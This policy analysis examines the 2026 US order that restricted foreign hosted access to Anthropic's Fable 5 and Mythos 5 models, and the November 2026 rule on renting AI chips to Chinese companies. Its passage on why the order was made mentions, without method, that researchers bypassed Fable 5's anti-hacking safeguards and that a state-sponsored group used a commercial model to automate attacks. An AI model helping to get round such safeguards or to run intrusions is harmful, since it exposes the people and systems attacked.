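The order was new because it restricted foreign use of a model even when its weights stayed on the server. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the question travels to a server, the model works out an answer there, and the answer travels back. The weights never leave the server. If Anthropic instead sent the weights to Toronto, whoever held them could run the model without Anthropic, remove the safeguards and pass on copies. BIS's only earlier control on AI models, in the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the transfer of weights, and the government never enforced it.

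Hosted use is safer to allow because the developer can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to help detect abuse. But hosted use leaves an allied customer more exposed, because a foreign government can order the developer to cut that customer off.

BIS had long treated hosted use as outside its rules. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It gave the same advice about renting computing power, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The quotation is from WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The cloud industry relied on these opinions, which are still on the agency's website.

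The letter was also hard to reconcile with the EAR's narrow definition of "technology", since an answer about Canadian contract law is not know-how for making or using a controlled item. Working code for breaking into a particular system might be, but Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not specify which items the models were supposed to help anyone develop, produce or use. BIS was targeting only the models' hacking abilities if the letter is read narrowly, but on a broad reading, any American company may be exporting if it serves foreigners with an AI model over the internet or lets foreign engineers work on one.

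Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have settled part of the question by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently believing that it needed the extra authority, yet in the June letter it acted as if it already had that power. The bill had still not passed in November 2026, when BIS restricted remote access to AI chips without it.

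Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that Legion had a contractual right to the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The order ended a week later, and Legion dropped the suit in July. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

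No court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so the government can rely on that theory again. An order that lasts only a few weeks will probably end before a judge can rule on it.

### The case for the order

The letter, a copy of which Bloomberg saw, threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers.

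Facts that Anthropic itself has published make the worry reasonable. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep ordinary customers from using those abilities. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way round the safeguards, and foreign spies would certainly try. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Mayer Brown, though doubtful about the law, accepts that the public record supports the claimed risk from foreign military intelligence.

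An American official told the New York Post, in a story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), that exempting even a G7 country would be "completely illogical", since Washington was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. This argument has some merit, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in London under a British name, and a faulty safeguard is faulty in every country. But the same argument applies to accounts opened in the United States, and the order did not restrict Americans.

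Export law probably explains why the order applied to foreigners. The executive order of 2 June had made testing voluntary, and export controls let the department act the same day. Those controls apply by nationality and destination, so the department could use them to restrict foreigners but not others.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, that it would comply but considered the order a misunderstanding. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the reported weakness was narrow, and that other publicly available models could produce the same results. It argued that if such a finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that the government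 should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic's tests over the next two weeks supported its position. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. If that is right, a Chinese agency had nothing to gain by getting these particular results from Fable. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

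Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic focused on what the reported weakness had let anyone do, which was very little. The government may have been more concerned that the remaining safeguards had gaps too, since one gap makes a second more likely. The two sides had not agreed on either point in June. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no common scale for how serious a bypass is, which leaves governments without a standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

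Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes the lawsuits that followed, in which one court blocked one designation and another court upheld a second. The dispute can't explain everything, because in late June OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. But OpenAI did so without a licence requirement, which suggests that a developer on better terms with Washington could settle the same concern by agreement.

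### How the order ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warning of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

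In a post announcing the withdrawal, Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The underlying model had not changed. The department seems to have accepted what Anthropic had argued from the start, that good safeguards can make such a model fit for export.

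Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, the German broadcaster DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. The letter also warned that controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the technology site Noqta (2026). Allied customers' access therefore depends on whether an American company keeps its promises to its own government, under an arrangement to which no ally is a party.

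The US government's use of discretion worked, judged by what it obtained. In 18 days it got a stronger filter and firm promises of early testing from Anthropic, which it had been fighting since February. It would have gotten some of this anyway, since Anthropic had been letting American officials test its models for nearly two years.

### What allied governments asked for

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the order trying to get British users exempted. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) confirms that Britain asked for an exemption and that Washington refused. According to a Telegraph report cited in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, one source put Britain's chances at "zero", and officials indicated that any relaxation of the order would apply worldwide. They relaxed it for all countries two weeks later.

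The refusal stung Britain because its AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test the model, spending weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. The New Statesman (2026) concluded that there was "no exception for best friends". It also reported that some former opponents of Brexit were privately glad that Britain could make its own deals with Washington on AI. That freedom did not get Britain different treatment from other countries in June.

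Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters on 14 June, but he added that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe, as Kerry reports. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was more conciliatory and said that Europe and the United States should work together on AI, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The Commission still wanted Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and only Washington could restore access.

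France's president, Emmanuel Macron, made the commercial argument most directly, telling reporters that nobody in Europe would buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Washington's 2025 AI strategy aims to spread American AI around the world, and Kerry argues that the order undermined it. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. The Obama administration tightened its surveillance rules, but European distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

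### The "trusted partners" talks

The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after the order. European leaders and American officials, mainly Lutnick, discussed a scheme that would give trusted partners access to the strongest American models. A source told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Any French hospital could use the models if Washington trusted France as a whole, but if it trusted only individual companies, the hospital would have to get onto a list itself, as buyers in the UAE do for chips.

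Macron led a session with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on 17 June to seek a way forward, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that G7 leaders promised closer coordination on AI risks that day, but that the scheme was still under discussion. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* noted that Washington had made no commitments.

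The scheme appears to have gone no further. Once the controls ended, the allies had less reason to press for it and Washington had less to offer. Later that summer the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* was still calling for a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes, and found that the political structure for one was missing. By then the administration had hardened its tone. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the White House now judged partners by how much they helped the United States win the AI race, and that shared values and security interests were no longer enough.

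### Who has had the models since

Anyone can use the Fable models, which Anthropic has updated twice since June. The Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards, have reached allies late and unevenly.

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, at first only to selected American organisations, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), a Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for ENISA's access and said that the agency also had OpenAI's latest models. The EU had obtained access by negotiating with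 each company separately.

The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American bodies did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain feared Washington would become the only government to review the strongest models. Others thought it might be a one-off decision. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that the next launch would show which view was right. The institute again took part in testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to News.at's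 *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biology, but it is unclear whether foreign applicants are as likely to pass as American ones. If an ally were refused access, it would struggle to tell whether the company or the government had made the decision. The administration has not published its AI security framework, though groups on the American left and right have asked it to.

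### The six questions

The order took effect without notice. Even the November 2026 chip rule became public a few days before it took effect, and the Korean chipmakers had 120 days. The department could argue that a faulty safeguard requires immediate action, since warning users of a ban also warns anyone who wants to exploit the fault. That is a good argument for a sudden order on a Friday, but it does not explain why the order was still in force for Fable two weeks later.

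Developers had no published criteria for predicting which models would need a licence or what would lift the requirement. The executive order of 2 June uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government wants to test first. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publicly specifies when European regulators may demand access to a model. BIS had a better tool available in 0Y521, a holding category for items it wants to control before giving them a permanent place on its list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this category to publish the technical features that worry it.

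The order was lifted much faster than an ordinary licence application is decided. American partners regained access to Mythos 5 in two weeks and users worldwide had access to Fable 5 in under three, while licence applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. Neither outcome followed a published procedure, and the timing of the next one will depend on how quickly the company and the department reach terms.

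Customers and allied governments learned most of what they knew about the order, including the reasons for it, from Anthropic and the press. Three days after the order, the law firm Bristows was still advising clients that the security concern "is not clear" (*Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, 2026).

The order did not protect existing contracts. When a government restricts chips, it can let shipments already in transit arrive, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. Customers of a hosted model receive no shipment, but the department could have let existing customers continue while barring new ones.

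The reversal was the quickest of any AI case so far. BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, and the Korean factories have not regained their old status.

### Building models or securing access

The order revived an old European argument about whether to build AI at home or to obtain firmer promises from the Americans.

Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French developer Mistral, wants Europe to build its own models. He points out that Europeans had no part in the decision to restore access. According to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, he warns that Europe will otherwise spend trillions of euros renting second-rate export versions of American models. Mensch has a commercial interest in European models, but his point about control is still valid. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a fully British frontier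 model.

The obstacle to a home-grown European model is scale. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo economic institute, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, against 75% for the United States, and wants more data centres, chip factories and power plants. A study for CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, priced European independence in AI at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA's members would lose sales to a European rival, so its figure is likely to be high. Even with its own model, the EU would need American chips for the data centres, so it would still depend on American export licences, for chips rather than models.

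Contracts are cheaper, and the American models are better. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. Such promises offer some protection against a careless order but little against a sudden one. Legion, for example, had a contract and went to court within 11 days, but the dispute ended before a judge could rule.

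The length of the outage also matters because cloud providers commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. A service that is off for 18 days in a year is available 95% of the time. A hospital or a bank could not run anything essential on such a service, and a supplier cannot promise to do better when its government makes the decision. Only a promise from the US government would help, and that might not be firm. In its August 2025 joint statement with the EU, the United States undertook only to "endeavour" to ease chip exports.

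European governments seem likely to replace only some of their American technology. The German Marshall Fund expects them to move national security data to European systems over time and keep American technology for business. It cites the French domestic intelligence agency, which announced in June that it was replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French supplier, and a similar change at its German counterpart. These are the clearest changes of supplier from that summer, but both customers are intelligence agencies, and neither was replacing Anthropic.

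There is little sign that ordinary companies left Anthropic. Harris and Cho describe caution among American government contractors after Washington's actions against the company, but also a surge in users of its models. Investors were calm even during the ban and correctly expected it to end soon. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told DW that a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic announcing a listing by November at 85%, hardly changed in a week.

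The fact that few customers switched is not strong evidence that they were unconcerned. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most users could fall back on a slightly weaker one. Moving to OpenAI or Google would not have helped, because Washington could send either of them the same letter. The data-centre company in the worked example protected itself by waiting, since it had hundreds of millions of dollars to invest. A company that rents a model has committed much less money and can protect itself by keeping a second model ready. The only kind of model that no government can switch off is an open-weight one already on the customer's own machines. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one, Alibaba's Qwen.

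## The November 2026 rule on chips for Singapore, Malaysia and other partners

Five months after its order on Anthropic's models, the US government restricted remote access again, this time to chips. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also limits how much computing power a data centre in any country may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. It took effect on 19 November.

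Thailand is a US treaty ally, Singapore is a close security partner, and the other three have looser defence ties with the US. The limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies in treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea, where most buyers still need no licence to install chips for their own use.

### Licences for five countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to any of the five countries, or to move them within one. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five.

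Officials decide applications case by case. They consider US national security and foreign policy, how effective the destination's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A hospital in Jakarta can improve its own security, but only Indonesia's government can pass an export control law.

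Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report on the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The first reports were due on 1 December, 12 days after the rule took effect.

The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Before the release, the news site The Information reported that Norway and South Africa would be on the list, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but neither was. Norway is a NATO ally that the AI Diffusion Rule had placed in the favoured group, so even the closest partners have some reason to watch for additions.

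### A limit of about 750 H100s for Chinese customers

Suppliers also need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. In H100s it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

At the limit, 750 H100s would cost roughly $19 million, based on the price of about $25,000 each implied by CSIS's estimate for the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because that rule's exception for small orders would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. The limit is also far too low for training a leading model, since 750 H100s running at peak speed would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that the earlier rule used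 to define the most advanced models.

BIS drafted the limit to stop customers from avoiding it by splitting their work between data centres, so data centres that share computing or workloads as a single system count as one. The limit also covers indirect use, such as when an operator in Osaka rents chips to a Japanese firm that trains models for a client in Shanghai. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them passing 750.

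The requirement also applies to chips that are already installed. An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. American operators are exempt in the five countries but not here. The main exception is for computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do. It does not cover systems that generate text or images, and anyone relying on it must report to BIS.

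Suppliers must check the data centre's customers as well as the data centre, and obtain its records on whether Chinese or other restricted parties own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains. Providing this information will be hard for landlords that supply only space and power. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

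Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement for the five countries and the limit for new shipments have both applied since 19 November. Some newspapers wrongly applied the 90-day delay to the whole rule. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, for example, reported that the rule would take effect 90 days after publication.

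BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a Chinese-owned company anywhere. It now says the rule always covered sales in which a Chinese company was the buyer behind the deal, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Holland & Knight says companies that read the rule more narrowly should report their own violations. Many of these companies will be surprised, given BIS's earlier advice to the cloud industry. The Straits Times reported that serving Chinese technology companies from these data centres had been legal until 16 November.

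### Israeli chip designers

The rule may disrupt chip designers in Israel, which is not one of the five countries, sooner than most buyers in Brazil. Most designers own no factory and pay companies such as TSMC to make their chips. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over the most powerful AI chips, whatever their destination, unless BIS has classed the designer as "approved" or "authorised".

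Only designers based in Taiwan or in BIS country groups A:1 or A:5 can be authorised, and Israel is in neither group. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that do not already have approved status. They can apply for it, but BIS had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A designer that learned of the rule on the day it took effect therefore had six weeks to apply.

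BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use factories in third countries to make advanced chips. Without it, a Chinese company could conceal its role by using a foreign designer. But the rule classifies designers by country, so an Israeli firm with no Chinese links is initially treated the same as a front company.

### Megaspeed and the American case

Many Chinese companies that cannot buy the strongest chips have rented them in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing could supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If that is roughly right, the ban on shipments was becoming much less effective, because a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to a Chinese company as one trained in China.

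Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the affair, is a cloud business founded in Singapore in 2023. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. It rented computing power in Malaysia to the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2024 US authorities began investigating whether it had also sent chips to China, but Megaspeed denies sending any.

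The size of any diversion is uncertain. Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* cites reports that at least $7.5 billion of chips reached China through companies tied to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. That is more than Megaspeed's known imports, so either other companies took part or the estimate is too high.

The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, the same day BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, including an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted chips and that it will challenge the listing,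 according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

According to one American indictment, smugglers used hairdryers to peel serial-number labels off real Nvidia servers and stuck them on dummy machines, so that inspectors would not notice the real ones had gone to China (News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026)). In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through South-East Asia. That is a good reason for the rule to include the four South-East Asian countries, but none of these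 cases involves Brazil.

Short notice is usually meant to keep buyers from stocking up, and that reason applied here too. On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived.

Washington's own conduct weakens its case. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to blacklist the company. Before then, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and was holding off on listing more than 100 Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Blacklisting Megaspeed in 2025 would have restricted the main suspect without affecting Singapore's universities.

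The United States also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The administration can answer that it licenses those sales case by case and withholds Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies could rent abroad. Still, a Singaporean company that must now wait for a licence may find it odd that the United States has been approving sales to Chinese companies.

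The US government was divided. The Commerce Department's own agency issued the rule, but the department announced it as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist and that Commerce had not acted. President Trump said one side wanted friendship with China and the other a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. Allied governments trying to predict US policy have to guess which side will prevail.

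### The partners' case

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the charge of diversion by saying that Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the chips billed to Singapore are shipped directly to other destinations and never enter the country. The 22% was worth $10.2 billion in the quarter to July 2025. If the 1% is a share of the same total, about $460 million of chips stayed in Singapore.

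The figures support Singapore's position that its own data centres are a small part of the trade, and Wong says the government knows exactly where those chips are. They also support Washington's concern about smuggling, because Singaporean companies order billions of dollars' worth of chips that Singapore's customs officers never see, which gives smugglers an obvious opportunity.

Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it had already helped with one inspection, at Megaspeed in June 2025. Its police and customs had opened their own investigation into the company that February. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said they learned of BIS's interest only around the time of the June check, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under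 US restrictions*.

Singapore also complains that it got little help in return. Super Micro gave its investigators very little information about servers in transactions involving Megaspeed, and the home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist despite repeated requests. Teo was more diplomatic and noted that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. The US agencies may have been protecting their own criminal case. The complaint still matters for licensing because BIS weighs a government's cooperation on enforcement when it decides applications, and that cooperation depends partly on help from Washington.

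Singapore's companies object to unequal treatment. Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that "two companies in the same building" could face quite different rules depending on where they are headquartered. The telecoms company Singtel needs a licence for new chips, while Digital Realty, an American operator in Singapore, thinks it may have a "better operating advantage".

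An American parent makes a company easier to police, but it is an imperfect test of trustworthiness. Super Micro and PaleBlueDot AI are both American, and PaleBlueDot, based in California, has been raising money to buy chips for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Singtel's AI service, by contrast, mostly serves public agencies and researchers in Singapore.

The five countries also differ in their export controls. Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its own, and Indonesia has no dedicated law, Maria Monica Wihardja of Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA. Malaysia had already begun requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. When the permit was new, analysts at MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, hoped it would "placate the US", according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact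 on Malaysia data centres*. The permit did not keep Malaysia off the list, but it may help individual applications.

Malaysia has chosen to comply. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rule, and the government asked them not to serve the blacklisted companies. In late November, the ministry had no figures on operators' Chinese customers and was still waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. The government also plans a law that will make data centres disclose their controlled chips, but it expects to present the bill in 2027, probably too late to help operators that must have a licence by February.

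Operators that comply may also get into trouble with Beijing. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could break China's law against foreign sanctions. Okun and Viterale warn in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that if China treats the new rule the same way, a company could break one country's law by obeying the other's. China has so far promised only "necessary measures".

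### Lenders stopped first

Banks reacted within days, because they had lent against contracts with Chinese customers. Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, according to The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*. Several bankers said they had paused or turned down deals with Chinese customers.

The clearest case is Zankore, an Indonesian company that plans to buy Nvidia chips and rent out their computing power, and whose backers include Nvidia. In September 2026 Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion. After the rule came out, its lenders asked whether the chips could legally go to Indonesia, and what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. Efforts to add lenders stalled, and Zankore had not drawn any of the money, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter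 bank scrutiny*. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told the newspaper that banks may now insist on seeing a US licence before they release money for chips.

In the worked example, a company delayed building until it knew whether it would get a licence. Here, its bank may force it to wait. Getting a licence would answer the lenders' first question, but the licence could still be withdrawn.

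In the months before the rule, some lenders financing chips for Chinese customers were already asking for large termination fees, bigger deposits and early repayment to protect themselves. GMI Cloud wants to borrow $300 million for chips in Thailand to serve China's Tencent, and one proposed clause would require it to repay the full loan if the United States added Tencent to a list of restricted companies.

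Banks have also had to work out whom the rule covers. PaleBlueDot AI borrowed $255 million for chips that Xiaohongshu would use in Japan. Japan is outside the five-country licence but not the limit on Chinese customers, although an early report described it as outside the rule altogether. At $25,000 per H100, even a fifth of the loan would buy about 2,000 chips, well over 750. Lenders are also asking whether the rule covers a site that PaleBlueDot plans in South Korea. If that site needs a licence, the US government will decide whether it may serve a Chinese social network.

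Malaysia has the most to lose. Analysts variously estimate that 30% to 45% of its data-centre capacity depends on Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. In its worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that a six-month disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Malaysian construction companies should fare better because they work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are exempt from the new country licence.

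Singtel expects "minimal" impact. It has already installed the chips for 4 of its AI service's 6 megawatts, and it will work with the Singapore government to get clearance and licences. Large banks have tightened their checks but have not left the business.

Washington wanted banks to stop financing computing power for Chinese companies, so the loss of those deals does not count against the rule. But it had no reason to want delays for buyers without Chinese customers, whose projects are waiting only because nobody can say when a licence will come. Three weeks of press reports, mostly from unnamed bankers, are not enough to establish how many such projects there are.

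### The six questions

| Question | Licences for the five countries | Limit on renting to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three days | Three days for new shipments, 90 for data centres already above the limit |
| Criteria | BIS published the factors it weighs, but no pass mark. | The 12 million TPP limit is exact. Above it, BIS decides case by case. |
| Time | The usual rules allow BIS 90 days. | Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence. |
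| Reasons | BIS cited the same risk of diversion for all five. | BIS cited the use of advanced models for weapons, spying and disinformation. |
| Existing contracts | Chips already on their way could arrive until 21 December. Other orders need a licence. | Rental contracts above the limit need a licence by 17 February. |
| Reversal | BIS has reversed nothing, and may add countries. | BIS has reversed nothing, and may extend the requirement by letter to single companies. |

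Existing operators that apply on 19 November may not get a decision before the deadline. At the 2025 average of 62 days, the decision would come around 20 January. If a case took the full 90 days, the decision would come on 17 February, the day of the deadline, and any pause in the clock would push it later. BIS has not said whether an operator with a pending application may keep serving its customers.

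### Talks on trusted access and bills in Congress

On 17 November, the day after the rule came out, Teo met Kessler, the head of BIS. According to Singapore's account, they agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" to give users in Singapore continued trusted access to American technology. Neither side announced an exemption or a date. Chen reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has since said that Washington wants Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres".

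A list of approved buyers, like the one BIS wrote for the UAE, would solve much of Singtel's problem. Singapore's enforcement record and offer of inspections give it a strong claim to one. The G7's talks on "trusted partners" in June also began with goodwill and faded, but Singapore's government has more reason to keep pressing because the restriction is still in force.

BIS says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and may penalise the whole country with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower place in its country groups. Chen warns that a single data centre in Singapore that ignored the February deadline could seriously damage Singapore's relations with Washington.

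BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could amend the rule in response. Congress may move first. Four bills await a vote, and Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that lawmakers were preparing to attach chip-control bills to the year-end defence legislation:

- The Chip Security Act would require officials to verify where advanced chips are going before they approve an export, which could lengthen the wait for a licence.
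- The Remote Access Security Act, which was already before Congress in June, would make a court challenge to the November rule less likely to succeed. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.
- The MATCH Act would press partners to align their controls on chipmaking machines with America's, and would restrict their companies directly if they refused.
- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip exports. An allied buyer with BIS's approval could then still lose the sale in a vote.

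Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

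## Japan's 2019 licence change for South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that exporters of three chipmaking materials would need a separate licence for each contract with a South Korean buyer. In August it removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. Japan had undone both changes by July 2023, so trade figures can show whether buyers came back afterwards. Japan and South Korea are both treaty allies of the United States but not of each other, though in 2019 they were security partners that shared military intelligence.

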